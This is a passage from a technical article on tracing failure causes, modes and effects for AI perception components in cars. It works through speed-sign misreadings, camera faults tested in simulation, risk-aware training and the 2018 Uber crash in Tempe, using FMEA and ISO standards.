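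However, the shortcut does affect the safety goal derived from that row, which is reliable detection in diverse and previously unseen scenarios. This goal applies only to the detector, and no detector will meet it completely. A table that included the tracker and the planner would suggest other remedies, such as a longer memory for lost objects, a second sensor or a lower speed in fog. It would also give the detector's developers a target they could test, such as a limit on how often 24 or more misses occur in one approach.

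An analyst can also leave out the middle of the chain by deciding that a component does not need tracing. ISO 26262 combines ratings for severity, exposure and controllability into an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. The lowest combinations get the label QM ("quality management") instead of a level, which means that ordinary quality control is enough. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that engineers too readily take QM to mean "not relevant to safety", and that AI components with this label still need their effects traced.

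Their case is a system that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel, but only on motorways. A perception component decides whether the car is on a suitable road. In the scenario, the car is on a similar-looking road beside the motorway, but the component places it on the motorway. The system offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. The system then computes a wrong path, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle, although nothing has broken. In the HARA the event scores S2 for severity, with low exposure and medium controllability, which gives QM. The stated reason is that the driver is responsible for switching the function on only where it is safe. But the driver is accepting the system's offer, and may not know which roads qualify.

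The SOTIF analysis of the same event gives the same scores for severity and controllability but leads to a different conclusion. Under ISO 21448, any hazard that scores above zero on both calls for a closer look at the remaining risk, however rarely the situation arises. Abbaspour and colleagues assume for the sake of the example that this risk is too high, so their case supports tracing the effects but doesn't show how often tracing will reveal something serious. From the trace they derive requirements that a QM label would not have prompted. One is that the component must compute, at least five times a second, its confidence that the car is on a permitted road. If the confidence falls below 0.80, the system must alert the driver and begin to slow down within a tenth of a second.

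The component would have been harder to overlook on a FMECA worksheet. Severity categories under MIL-STD-1629A don't depend on exposure, so a wrong road classification that can end in a collision at speed is Category I or II from the start. The rarity of motorway-like roads beside motorways would be considered only at the criticality step, when the failure already has a row on the worksheet.

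## A misread speed-limit sign: cause, failure mode or effect

A component that reads speed-limit signs can fail by reporting a wrong limit. Unlike a missed vehicle, which leaves a gap in a detector's output, a wrong limit looks as valid as the right one. Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024), in *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI*, examined such a component in a cruise control that follows the posted limit. They worked from the failure types in the *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook* (2019), a common reference in the car industry. Under the handbook's method, the same misreading can be a cause, a failure mode or an effect, depending on which part of the car the analyst is studying.

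### Two outputs and their failure modes

The feature has four blocks. A camera turns the scene into digital images. An AI module, typically a convolutional neural network (a design suited to images), finds the signs, classifies them and tracks them from one image to the next. The cruise control calculates how the speed should change, and the engine, transmission and brakes make the change. The camera and the AI module form the sign-recognition system.

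The AI module sends the cruise control the upcoming speed limit and the distance to the point where it starts to apply, which is normally the sign itself. Some cars already have features like this, and drivers complain about them. In some cases the car brakes dangerously hard because the system has detected too low a limit. In others the system misses a sign and the car keeps going above the limit.

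The speed limit is a categorical output that can take only the values on the country's signs, so the system might report 30 or 80 but never 47. The distance is a continuous quantity in metres. Campean and colleagues use this difference to decide which failure types apply to each output. The table gives illustrative entries for both outputs under the handbook's seven failure types and an eighth that they added.

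| Failure type | Speed limit | Distance to the sign |
|---|---|---|
| No function | No limit reported for a sign that is there | No distance reported |
| Partial function | Wrong limit, such as 80 for a 30 sign | Sign reported as nearer than it is |
| Degraded function | Does not apply | Error that grows over months as the camera shifts |
| Intermittent function | Limit comes and goes between images | Distance comes and goes between images |
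| Unintended function | Limit reported where there is no sign | Distance to a sign that does not exist |
| Exceeding function | Does not apply | Sign reported as farther away than it is |
| Delayed function | Right limit, after the specified time | Right distance, after the specified time |
| Early function (added) | Right limit, before the specified time | Right distance, before the specified time |

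Two of the types do not apply to the speed limit because it is a category, and degraded information about a category is wrong information. Campean and colleagues put every wrong limit that arrives on time under partial function. They added early function as a separate type to help teams label premature output consistently and to remind engineers to look for it.

Campean and colleagues analyse the two outputs, speed limit and distance, separately because they reason that the distance can be right even when the limit is wrong. That is true when a sign is misread, but a missed sign removes both outputs. A sign that looks small and blurred will probably degrade both too. They do say that engineers should account for correlation between dependent failure modes.

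Under the handbook's guidance, a wrong input counts as a failure mode of the function that produced it. If dirt on the lens blurs the image, the analyst records the blur on the camera's sheet. But an image can have the specified resolution and colours and still show a sign half covered in snow. If the module misreads that sign, the misreading counts as a failure of the module.

### The focus element

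The handbook merged two older guides, one from the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) in the United States and one from the VDA, the German Association of the Automotive Industry. Before the merger, suppliers who sold to both sides had to rate failures on two sets of tables. According to *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a brochure from the VDA's quality management centre (VDA QMC), the two groups set out to align the tables and then decided to align other parts of the method. The carmakers that accept the merged handbook include General Motors, Ford, Stellantis, BMW and Volkswagen, according to AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis*.

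*Understanding AIAG-VDA’s FMEA Process and Approach* (Rowzee, 2020) describes the "failure chain" around the *focus element*, a new concept that refers to the part the analyst is currently studying. The failure mode occurs at the focus element, the failure effect one level up, and the failure cause one level down.

Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h reaches a worn sign that lowers the limit to 30, and the sign-recognition system reports 80. A 3 and an 8 look similar in a blurred image. The illustrative table below shifts the focus of the analysis to successively higher levels of the car, with the misreading in bold.

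| Focus element | Failure cause | Failure mode | Failure effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier in the AI module | Too few worn signs in the training data | Classifier labels the 30 sign as 80 | **System reports a limit of 80** |
| Sign-recognition system | Classifier labels the 30 sign as 80 | **System reports a limit of 80** | Car passes the sign at 50 and speeds up to 80 |
| Vehicle | **System reports a limit of 80** | Car passes the sign at 50 and speeds up to 80 | Car hits a pedestrian |

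The misreading is first an effect, then the failure mode and finally a cause, just as entries changed role between the linked worksheets for the missed vehicle.

The cause in the first row doesn't really fit the scheme. Rowzee writes that causes typically belong to the components of the focus element, but a trained classifier, like the detector, has no such components to name. A gap in the training data is a fault in how people made the classifier.

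Rowzee, whose article is sponsored content for the FMEA software and training company Omnex, also objects that most design-related causes arise at the interfaces between parts, which the handbook's emphasis on components doesn't deal with properly. The cruise control could easily have such a fault. If the AI module sends a bare number in kilometres per hour and the cruise control takes it as miles per hour, a correctly read 80 becomes almost 130 km/h. Neither part has failed by its own specification, so an analyst looking for a broken component one level down would not find one.

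### Mapping the chain onto the military worksheet

On the military worksheet, the sign-recognition system would have a single row with three effects. The local effect is a wrong limit at the system's output, the next-higher effect is the car speeding up past the sign, and the end effect is a collision. Most of these entries have a counterpart in the handbook.

| Military worksheet | Closest match in the handbook | Where they differ |
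|---|---|---|
| Cause | Failure cause | The handbook normally places it one level down |
| Failure mode | Failure mode | No real difference |
| Local effect | None | The failure mode has to do for both |
| Next-higher effect | Failure effect | No real difference |
| End effect | Failure effect at the top of the linked chain | The analyst may have to follow links to find it |
| Failure detection method | Monitoring, in the supplement FMEA-MSR | "Detection" in a design FMEA means tests before release |
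| Compensating provisions | System response, in FMEA-MSR | A response can lower the severity rating |

The missing local effect matters little here, because it would only repeat the failure mode. The end effect matters more, because a wrong number on a data line harms nobody by itself. To rate the severity, an analyst has to know what happens to the car. VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025) describes the handbook's fourth step, in which the team links the malfunctions of all the parts into a failure network and the analyst can follow the links up to the vehicle.

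Those links often cross from one company to another. A supplier's chain may stop at "system reports a limit of 80", leaving the carmaker to continue it. VDA recommends that the companies agree on scope and format in advance, that the supplier list its assumptions about use, and that the carmaker check the analysis against the actual car. Its example is a sensor that works up to 85°C but sits in a part of the car that can reach 100°C. For a sign reader, the supplier might have assumed that the limit would only appear on the dashboard, where the driver could ignore an implausible value. If the carmaker feeds the limit to the cruise control, a misreading by the same module becomes much more serious.

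The next-higher effect and the end effect are easy to mix up. AIAG & VDA (2020), in its corrections to the handbook, renamed one figure from a view of the "Product End Item" to one of the "Next Higher Level Item". Analysts can also disagree about how far the end effect goes. In a separate example that ranks software functions by criticality, VDA gives the consequence of a misread sign as "speeding violations". Under the military rule, which uses the worst potential consequence, the end effect would be a collision, in Category I.

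A *process FMEA*, which studies how people make a product, has three effects in each row: the effects on the company's own plant, on the plant that receives the product and on the end user. The team uses the highest of the three severity ratings. These effects describe who suffers from the failure, so they don't correspond to local, next-higher and end effects. For example, a fault that injures a worker on the assembly line has its worst effect in the company's own plant.

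### FMEA-MSR and the milder effect

A design FMEA mainly covers what engineers can prevent or find before the car goes on sale. The handbook's supplement, FMEA-MSR (monitoring and system response), covers failures on the road. SAE International also included it in the 2021 edition of its own standard. The supplement follows the same seven steps as a design FMEA but uses different ratings. Balboena Bregalda (2023), in *FMEA application to ensure cybersecurity*, explains that frequency replaces occurrence and monitoring replaces detection. A component that can detect an error triggers an event with a milder impact than the original fault.

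One failure can therefore have two effects. The handbook shows both in a diagram called a *hybrid failure net*, which Ansys supports in its FMEA software. The primary effect follows if the diagnostics are missing or inadequate, and the mitigated effect follows if the system responds.

A monitor for the misread sign would need a second source of information, because 80 is a valid speed limit and a range check would not catch the error. VDA recommends backing up sign recognition with map data and messages from other vehicles or the roadside. If the map lists 30 for this road, the cruise control could use the lower number and warn the driver. The primary effect would still be that the car speeds up to 80, while the mitigated effect would be that it slows to 30 and shows a warning on the dashboard.

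When monitoring has the best rating, 1, the analyst uses the severity of the mitigated effect. In the military worksheet, the map would instead be a compensating provision and the row would stay in Category I. The handbook's rating better reflects how the finished car behaves, but only if the monitor is as good as the analyst thinks.

The monitor also has to be fast enough. The *fault tolerant time interval* is the shortest time between a fault and the hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. If the system misreads the sign from 100 m away, the car reaches it 7.2 seconds later, still at 50 km/h, which is too fast for the new limit. If that is taken as the hazardous event, a map check that took ten seconds would get the worst monitoring rating, 10, however accurate it was. The handbook originally defined the interval as the maximum time before the event, and AIAG & VDA corrected this to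 the minimum. Under the original definition, a safeguard could have passed even if it was fast enough only when the event took the longest to occur.

Balboena Bregalda adds that errors in the monitoring fall outside FMEA-MSR and belong in the design FMEA, if the team thinks them worth including. They seem worth including here, because a temporary sign at roadworks may show 30 while the map used to check the camera still has 80. If the map takes priority over the camera's correct reading, the safeguard causes the speeding. VDA lists temporary signs and construction sites among the scenarios to test, but warns that FMEA-MSR covers only operating states that somebody has already defined.

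### Grading a late output

The right limit can also arrive late. Campean and colleagues found two ways to label this: as an intermittent function if the rest of the system can compensate for the delay, or as no function if the delay is significant. To choose between them, the analyst has to look at what the delay does to the car, so the effect determines the failure mode. Campean and colleagues warn that this can bias the judgement of effects. An analyst who expects a late reading to be harmless will choose the milder label, which will then seem to confirm that expectation.

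Their remedy is to write the grading into the specification. The timing requirement should give a target and state how to grade each amount of delay, so the analyst only has to compare the delay with the specification.

Some arithmetic shows how well this works. Suppose that the camera can first read a sign from 100 m away and that the limit reaches the cruise control after a delay of *t* seconds. If the car drives at speed *v₁* until then and must be down to *v₂* at the sign, with both speeds in metres per second, the steady braking it needs is:

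required braking = (v₁² − v₂²) / (2 × (100 − v₁ × t))

| Delay | From 50 to 30 km/h | From 80 to 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.6 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
| 1 s | 0.7 m/s² | 1.9 m/s² |
| 2 s | 0.9 m/s² | 2.7 m/s² |
| 3 s | 1.1 m/s² | 4.5 m/s² |
| 4 s | 1.4 m/s² | 13.5 m/s² |

A four-second delay hardly matters in town, but on the faster road it requires harder braking than an ordinary car can manage. A specification that graded delays only in seconds would give both cases the same label. To distinguish them, it would need either separate grades for different speeds or grades based on the distance left to the sign when the limit arrives.

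Even with this remedy, the definition of the failure mode still depends on consequences, because the engineers who set those grades would have to use figures like the ones in the table. But they do that reasoning earlier, once and openly, so different teams can then classify the same delay consistently without arguing about how dangerous it is. The frame counts for the missed stationary vehicle worked in the same way.

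The specification also has to state the point from which delay is measured. Campean and colleagues require the module to finish processing each image before the next one arrives, which at 20 images a second would allow 50 milliseconds. Delays of several seconds arise when the network processes every image on time but fails to recognise the sign in many of them. If it finds nothing in the first 60 images and recognises the sign in the 61st, one analyst could record 60 cases of no function and another a single delay of three seconds. Delay should probably be measured from the moment the sign comes within a stated distance, such as the 100 m above.

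FMEA-MSR also uses a time limit that depends on consequences, since the fault tolerant time interval ends with a hazardous event. Analysts use that limit to rate a safeguard, and it doesn't affect the name of the failure mode, so the warning about bias doesn't apply in the same way.

### Misclassifications and development steps as rows

Campean and colleagues' scheme puts nearly every wrong speed limit under one failure type, which is rather coarse for a classifier. *A Safety Analysis Method for Perceptual Components in Automated Driving* (Salay, Angus and Czarnecki, 2019) starts from the classifier. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues) describes that work as an FMEA of a classification model with a case study in automated driving.

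For a classifier, the natural failure mode is a particular confusion, in which the model outputs a specific wrong class for a given true class. The effect is what the car does as a result. If the model reads 30 as 80, the car speeds through a slow zone. If it reads 80 as 30, the car brakes hard and the driver behind may run into it. Reading 80 as 70 has almost no effect. Ten possible limits give 90 such confusions, too many to trace one by one, but an analyst could group them by direction and size.

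Schmitt and colleagues, from the automated-driving company Torc Robotics and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, applied FMEA to the process of developing a model, not to the car. Each row of their process FMEA, called ML FMEA, covers one of eleven steps. In the first five, the team decides what data it needs, collects it, stores it, checks its quality and prepares it for training. The team then trains the model, adjusts its settings and studies its errors. In the last three steps, the team deploys the model, confirms that it works on new data and learns from how it performs in use.

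In a process FMEA, the effect of a failure is what goes wrong with the process's objectives and deliverables (Quality Digest, 2020). Here the deliverable is the trained model. If the team gathers too few pictures of worn 30 signs in the second step, the effect is a classifier that tends to read such signs as 80. The gap in the training data, which was an awkward cause in the classifier's row above because it belonged to no component, now falls under a development step with its own row and remedies. For this failure, Schmitt and colleagues suggest sampling that deliberately includes rare cases.

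A failed development step affects every car that runs the model. It raises the error rate across many signs and roads, and the analyst cannot trace that increase to a single collision, as they can with one misreading. The word "late" also has a different meaning in the ML FMEA, where it refers to data that arrive so slowly that the team trains the model on data from the wrong season.

The template also makes it hard to distinguish causes from effects. Schmitt and colleagues match their column for causes in the development process to the column for *effects* in an ordinary process FMEA. They describe "Poor handling of missing values can introduce biases" in the text as a potential failure of the preprocessing step, but the template lists it as a cause of another failure mode, insufficient data processing, even though "can introduce biases" describes an effect.

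The template has a separate column for the effect on the higher-level system or the customer, which the user has to fill in. There, the user would have to connect a shortage of worn signs to a car driving at 80 in a 30 zone. Schmitt and colleagues leave a worked example to a later publication, so it isn't yet clear how a team would get from a development step to a severity rating.

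## Camera faults measured at the image, the detector and the car

A vehicle camera's parts break in familiar ways, so an analyst can start its worksheet with the ordinary hardware approach. The effects one level up are harder to predict, because a neural network receives the damaged image and nobody can work out on paper what it will do. Secci and Ceccarelli (2020) studied these effects by experiment in *On failures of RGB cameras and their effects in autonomous driving applications*. They carried out an FMEA of a camera, reproduced its faults in software, and fed the damaged images to a network driving a simulated car. In a longer version of the study, they also tested six networks that detect cars.

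They gave the faults no risk ratings because they had no credible data to base them on. The simulated collisions were meant to provide that data.

### From a broken part to a damaged image

The FMEA divides the camera into five components: the lens, the body, the Bayer filter (a mosaic of red, green and blue filters that lets the sensor record colour), the image sensor, and a processor that turns the sensor's raw readings into the output image. For each of nearly thirty failures, Secci and Ceccarelli describe the cause and the effect on that image.

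A camera fault can cause the image to be missing or altered. If water reaches the electronics or the processor stops responding, the camera will probably send nothing. The driving software can easily detect a missing image, although it can't recover it. An altered image is harder to detect because it still arrives on time and in the right format. On the lens's worksheet, a focusing fault has the next-higher effect "camera sends a blurred image". The analyst also has to enter an end effect, but at this point could only guess how the blur would affect the car.

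Some faults produce nearly the same picture. A broken vibration-reduction unit blurs the image much as a badly focused lens does, and dust on the sensor looks like dirt on the glass. Secci and Ceccarelli merged such faults for the simulation. The faults should probably keep separate rows on a worksheet, since anyone can wipe the outside of a lens but cleaning the inside may take a specialist. Their effects from the image upwards can still be traced together.

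The simulation excluded faults that produce no image, faults with no single typical effect (heat, sand, salt water) and a few rare ones. The remaining 31 configurations included some faults at several strengths, such as 1, 50, 200 or 1,000 dead pixels. The longer version applied 130 configurations to the images for the detectors. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) is a newer collection for this kind of test, with 12 types of camera degradation at five severities applied to ten real driving videos. It covers only the effect on the image, so an analyst would still have to test a detector or a car with the videos.

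### Average precision at the detector

The usual score for a detector is *average precision*. Testers sort the detector's boxes from most to least confident and go down the list. At each correct box they note the precision so far, which is the share of boxes up to that point that contain a real car. They add up these values and divide by the number of real cars, so a car that the detector never finds contributes zero. (Benchmarks differ slightly in how they do the averaging.)

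Suppose an image contains four cars and the detector's boxes are, in order, correct, correct, wrong and correct. The precisions at the correct boxes are 1, 1 and 0.75, so the average precision is 2.75 / 4, or 0.69. If the lens then goes out of focus and the boxes are correct, wrong and correct, the precisions are 1 and 0.67, and the average precision drops to 0.42. The drop is the same whether the car that is no longer detected was parked across the road or stopped directly ahead.

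Secci and Ceccarelli recommend that designers always treat camera faults as a credible threat because of how much the faults affected the different detectors. For a FMECA, a drop in average precision is evidence about the next-higher effect. It shows that the detector's output has become worse on average, but not which objects the detector misses or for how long.

### Collisions in a simulated town

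Secci and Ceccarelli used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to measure the end effect. Ten times a second, the driving network received the car's speed and one image of 384 by 160 pixels from the camera, which was the only sensor covering the road. The network used these to place five points on the image for the car to follow, and a simple controller converted the points into steering, throttle and braking.

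Each configuration had 150 runs in a town with 50 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians. Some routes were straight, some had one turn and others were longer. The weather was sunny, cloudy and wet, or very rainy. In these runs the software damaged every image, and another 150 runs had no fault. A run ended at the first collision and succeeded if the car reached its destination in time. The runs with and without a fault are closely comparable because the other vehicles and the pedestrians started from the same positions each time.

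The 2020 experiment consisted of 4,800 runs, or about 160 hours of simulated driving. The longer version used 17 faults and 2,700 runs, or about 80 hours. The table gives the number of collisions in the 4,800-run experiment, recalculated from the published percentages. Those percentages cover only the five best and five worst faults in each kind of weather, so some entries are bounds rather than exact counts.

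| Fault | Sunny (51 runs) | Cloudy and wet (51 runs) | Hard rain (48 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| White image | 50 | 49 | 46 |
| Black image | 48 | 48 | 45 |
| Blur | 24 | 32 | 29 |
| Strong noise | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Brightness raised 2.5 times | 35 | 17 or fewer | 13 or fewer |
| Condensation on the lens | 17 or fewer | 18 | 13 |
| Grey image (no working Bayer filter) | 3 or more | 2 | 2 |
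| Banding (faint stripes) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A few runs succeeded even with a black or white image, mostly on straight roads, where the car drove ahead blindly and met no obstacles. Blur was among the worst faults even though the network's developers had included blurred images in its training, so training on a type of damage evidently doesn't protect a network against every strength of it.

Not all failed runs ended in a collision. One pattern of broken glass and one of ice were among the five worst faults by success rate, but neither was among the five with the most collisions in any weather. Many of those cars presumably ran out of time. Secci and Ceccarelli count a timeout as a safe failure because it typically means the car braked hard for something and never set off again. On a worksheet, "car stops and stays there" would be a separate end effect with its own severity category. Stopping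 is safe in an empty street but less so on a motorway.

### Did the worst faults for detectors cause the most collisions?

The most extreme camera faults almost have to be severe at all three levels: the image, the detector and the car. A completely black or white image shows no cars, so a detector's average precision must fall to roughly zero. The simulated car crashed in 286 of 300 runs with such images.

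For faults between the extremes, this experiment can't show whether average precision predicts collisions. The simulated driver was a separate network from the six detectors. It maps images directly to driving and never produces a list of cars to score. Its training had also covered noise, missing pixels and altered colours, which partly overlap with the faults. If a fault lowered a detector's score but didn't worsen the driving, average precision might be a poor guide to collisions, or the two networks might just have different weaknesses.

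When the image lost all its colour, for example, the car had two collisions in cloudy weather, the same number as with a working camera. A detector that relied on colour might have done much worse on the same images. To find out whether detector scores predict collisions, the same detector would have to go through both the detection and driving tests, with a tracker and planner using its output.

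Another limit is that the networks date from 2020 or earlier, and a current one might tolerate other faults. The damage was also constant. A real raindrop runs off the lens, and a wiper or heater may clear the rest, so a tracker would get good images in between.

### From collision counts to β and the criticality number

The Department of Defense gives four bands for β, the probability that a failure has its named consequence, and leaves the value to the analyst's judgement. The last column of the table shows the band for each camera fault, based on all 150 runs with that fault, after subtracting the four collisions that happened with a fault-free camera.

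| Expected effect | β | Camera faults |
|---|---|---|
| Actual loss | 1.00 | None |
| Probable loss | More than 0.10, less than 1.00 | White image (0.94), black image (0.91), blur (0.54), strong noise (0.31) |
| Possible loss | More than 0, up to 0.10 | Banding (0.01), one dead pixel (0.01) |
| No effect | 0 | None in this selection |

For blur, the calculation is (85 − 4) / 150 = 0.54. Without the subtraction, the analyst would blame the lens for crashes that would probably have happened anyway. The subtraction is unreliable when collisions are rare. In cloudy weather, the car crashed once with 1,000 dead pixels and twice with none, which gives a β of −0.02. A probability cannot be negative, and this result is obviously due to chance, as the single extra collision with one dead pixel may well be.

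β is one of four factors in the criticality number:

criticality number = β × α × λ × t

Here α is the failure mode ratio (the share of the part's failures that take this form), λ is the part's failure rate, and t is the operating time. Suppose, using invented figures, that cameras fail twice per million hours, 30% of the failures are blur, and a car drives 500 hours a year. The criticality number is then 0.54 × 0.3 × 0.000002 × 500, or about 0.00016 collisions per car per year, which would be about 16 a year in a fleet of 100,000 cars. The analyst adds up the criticality numbers for all of an item's failure modes in the same severity category. Because these numbers rest on subjective judgements, the Department of Defense allows their use only as indicators of relative priority.

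A measured β is less subjective, but this one applies only to the conditions of the test. Weather alone can change it considerably. With the brightness raised 2.5 times, β is 0.67 in sunshine and at most 0.29 in cloudy weather, where the images were already rather dark. With a milder pattern of ice, β is lower in sunshine (0.04) than in the other two kinds of weather (0.19). An analyst would need a β for each kind of weather, weighted by how often the car drives in it.

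The length of the run matters even more. An average run lasted two minutes, so 0.54 is the probability of a collision within about two minutes of driving with a blurred camera. If each additional two minutes carried the same risk, the probability after ten minutes would be 98%. The t in the formula doesn't correct for this, because it is the time during which the camera can fail, not the time the car keeps driving after the failure. β therefore depends on how quickly the fault is detected. Black and white images are easy to detect, so a car with a simple image monitor could stop almost at once, and blur might then be the more dangerous fault.

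β also depends on which consequence it refers to. The simulator ended a run at any collision, including a slow scrape, so 0.54 is too high if the worksheet lists the failure as Category I because somebody may die.

The formula suits a camera, which has a failure rate in the usual sense, but a detector that misses a car hasn't broken, so it has no λ. In *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (2022), Popov, Buerkle and colleagues in effect replace α × λ × t with the number of hazards the car meets and the probability that it overlooks one. A hazard here is a situation in which a collision could be less than five seconds away if the vehicle in front braked and the one behind sped up. From recordings of German motorways, they estimated that a hazard begins about 18 seconds after the last one ends, so a car would meet roughly 1.5 million in 9,100 hours. If it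 overlooked one in 10,000, it would miss about 150. With a β of about 0.0001 for each, the probability of an accident is almost 2%, in line with their result.

The β for overlooked hazards is thousands of times smaller than the one for blur, although both describe a car that fails to see something. An overlooked hazard lasts seconds and usually resolves itself, whereas a blurred camera stays blurred through every hazard that follows. The β for overlooked hazards is also an assumption, which Popov and colleagues varied. They report that the length of time for which the car overlooks a hazard had a negligible effect on safety. But in their model every overlooked hazard has the same chance of causing an accident however long it lasts, so they could hardly have found an effect. The stationary vehicle case is better evidence of whether duration matters, because a few tenths of a second without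 braking made the difference between a bruise and a death.

### Scoring an error by what it does to the driving

Newer studies mostly support the suspicion that a general accuracy score predicts the end effect poorly. The clearest figures concern planners. *Open-loop* tests compare a planner's output with a recorded drive, while in *closed-loop* tests the planner drives a simulated car, so its mistakes affect the situations it faces next. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found no significant correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores when the open-loop score was the distance between the planned path and the recorded one (a rank correlation of −0.36, p = 0.43). The planner UniAD had one of the smallest path errors but the second-worst driving score.

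A different open-loop score, from the benchmark NAVSIM, matched closed-loop driving much better. It simulates each plan for a few seconds and checks for problems such as collisions. Its correlation with closed-loop driving was 0.90 across eight planners, although the two rankings still differed for some planners. So the problem may be less open-loop testing itself than measuring the size of an error and ignoring its consequences.

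For detectors the picture is mixed. Kaul and colleagues score a false detection by the unnecessary braking it would cause. For each frame they calculate the steady braking needed to avoid the object that isn't there:

braking = (closing speed)² / (2 × (distance − closing speed × reaction time))

They then multiply the average by the number of seconds the false object persists. In one recording, a car travelling at about 8 m/s had a false object ahead of it for 19 seconds. The braking never exceeded 1.6 m/s², but in total it slowed the car by 7.2 m/s, nearly all of its speed.

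This score can reverse a ranking based on the number of false detections. On one dataset, the CenterPoint detector produced more false cars than the AB3DMOT system (40,172 against 36,239) but about a third less unnecessary braking in total, because its false cars disappeared sooner. For missed vehicles, the ordinary measure, which is the share of real vehicles found, ranked the three systems in the same order as the number of misses that would have required hard braking. This was true for cars and for trucks on both datasets. An analyst comparing whole detectors for missed vehicles may therefore lose little by using the ordinary measure, although it doesn't show which individual misses matter.

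Part of the problem is how testers define a miss. Kaul and colleagues match a reported object to a real one if their centres are within 2 m, so a car reported 2.1 m out of place counts as missed, even if a planner could handle the error. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes a planning-aware version of average precision that compares the corners of the boxes, since these determine whether the car has room to pass. It also leaves out objects hidden behind others. *EPSM* (2025) scores lane detection together with object detection, because an error in one can change how much an error in the other matters. On a dataset of simulated accidents, it identified dangerous errors that conventional scores did not reveal.

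*Fault injection*, the deliberate insertion of errors to observe their effects, gets closer to the end effect. The result depends on where the tester inserts the errors. According to *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), tests that inject faults into chips are typically isolated from the rest of the driving software. Tests that alter the perception system's output can delete or shift real objects but may not naturally create false ones. Injecting faults into the image, as with the camera faults, can cause either kind of error, but the tester can't choose which.

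After an injected fault causes a crash, the analyst still has to find out how each stage responded. *MoDitector* (2025) measures errors in each module separately. For the control module, it compares the car's actual movement with the planned movement, so a bad plan that the car followed accurately doesn't count as a control error. It also gives less weight to errors that occurred long before the crash. The next-higher column requires this kind of evidence, which a collision count doesn't provide.

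*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested complete driving systems with images altered to mislead them, and found that modules other than the learned models affected whether the attack worked. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) also records the vehicle's behaviour, including whether it completes the course, how it fails and how far it strays from its path.

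### Training the network on the consequences

Engineers can also use the effect of an error before the network is finished. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, start from a controller that acts on whatever the perception network reports. For every state of the system and every possible error, they calculate how badly things would go if the controller acted on the wrong report. They can base this risk on the average future or, more cautiously, on the worst ones. During training, they add it to the ordinary penalty for inaccuracy:

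total penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × risk of this error in this state

(This λ is a weight that the engineers choose, and has nothing to do with the failure rate.)

Their simplest example is a motor that must keep a pendulum upright, using a network that estimates the pendulum's angle from camera images. Suppose the pendulum leans by 0.2 radians. If the network outputs 0.4, the motor pushes harder than necessary but in the right direction. If the network outputs 0, the motor does nothing and the pendulum keeps falling. Both errors are 0.2 radians, so ordinary training penalises them equally. With the added risk term, the pendulum stayed within its limits for an average of 492 out of 500 time steps, up from 234.

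Corso and colleagues also used the risk to choose training images, concentrating on states where an error would make the most difference. These are not always the most dangerous states, because a pendulum that has tipped too far will fall whatever the network outputs. With 50 training examples chosen this way, the pendulum stayed up for all 500 steps in every trial, compared with an average of 152 steps when the examples were spread evenly.

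In a more realistic test, a camera on an aircraft had to detect other aircraft so that a controller could order a climb or a descent. The two techniques reduced the risk of collision by up to 37%. The risk calculation depends on the controller, so engineers who replace the controller have to recalculate the risks and, strictly speaking, retrain the network.

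## The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the car's logs. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and a technical report, *Vehicle Automation Report*, show how each stage of the software responded, which the collision counts from the camera experiment could not show.

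### The last 5.6 seconds

Uber's system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar (a laser scanner), and labelled each one as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It forecast each object's path from the object's earlier positions (its *tracking history*) and a *goal* that depended on the label. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane generally got the goal of following that lane. An "other" object got no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk also got no goal, but the software could still forecast a crossing from the measured speed if the label stayed "pedestrian". Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

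The table shows how the log recorded the pedestrian over time. The last column gives the constant deceleration that would have stopped the car before the point of impact, calculated from the logged speeds and distances.

| Time before impact | Label | Tracking history | Forecast path | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle (radar) | Begins | None | 1.8 m/s² |
| 5.2 s | Other (lidar) | None, new object | Stationary | 2.0 m/s² |
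| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Lost | Stationary | 2.5 m/s² |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Kept | Along the lane to the car's left | 2.7 m/s² |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Lost at each switch | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | 2.8 to 3.9 m/s² |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Lost | Stationary | 4.0 m/s² |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Kept | Along the left lane | 4.2 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | Other | Lost | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | About 7 m/s² |
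| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Lost | Along the car's own lane | More than 8 m/s² |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the right-hand side of an object it had classified as stationary. The pedestrian was walking from left to right, into the gap that the plan relied on. By 1.2 seconds the plan no longer worked. The system, which had never predicted that she would cross, registered an emergency because she was already in front of the car.

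The system then held back its brakes for one second. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, which may never have started. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h. (The car had already slowed a little from 72 km/h, but only for a right turn on its route.)

### Why "missed detection" is the wrong failure mode

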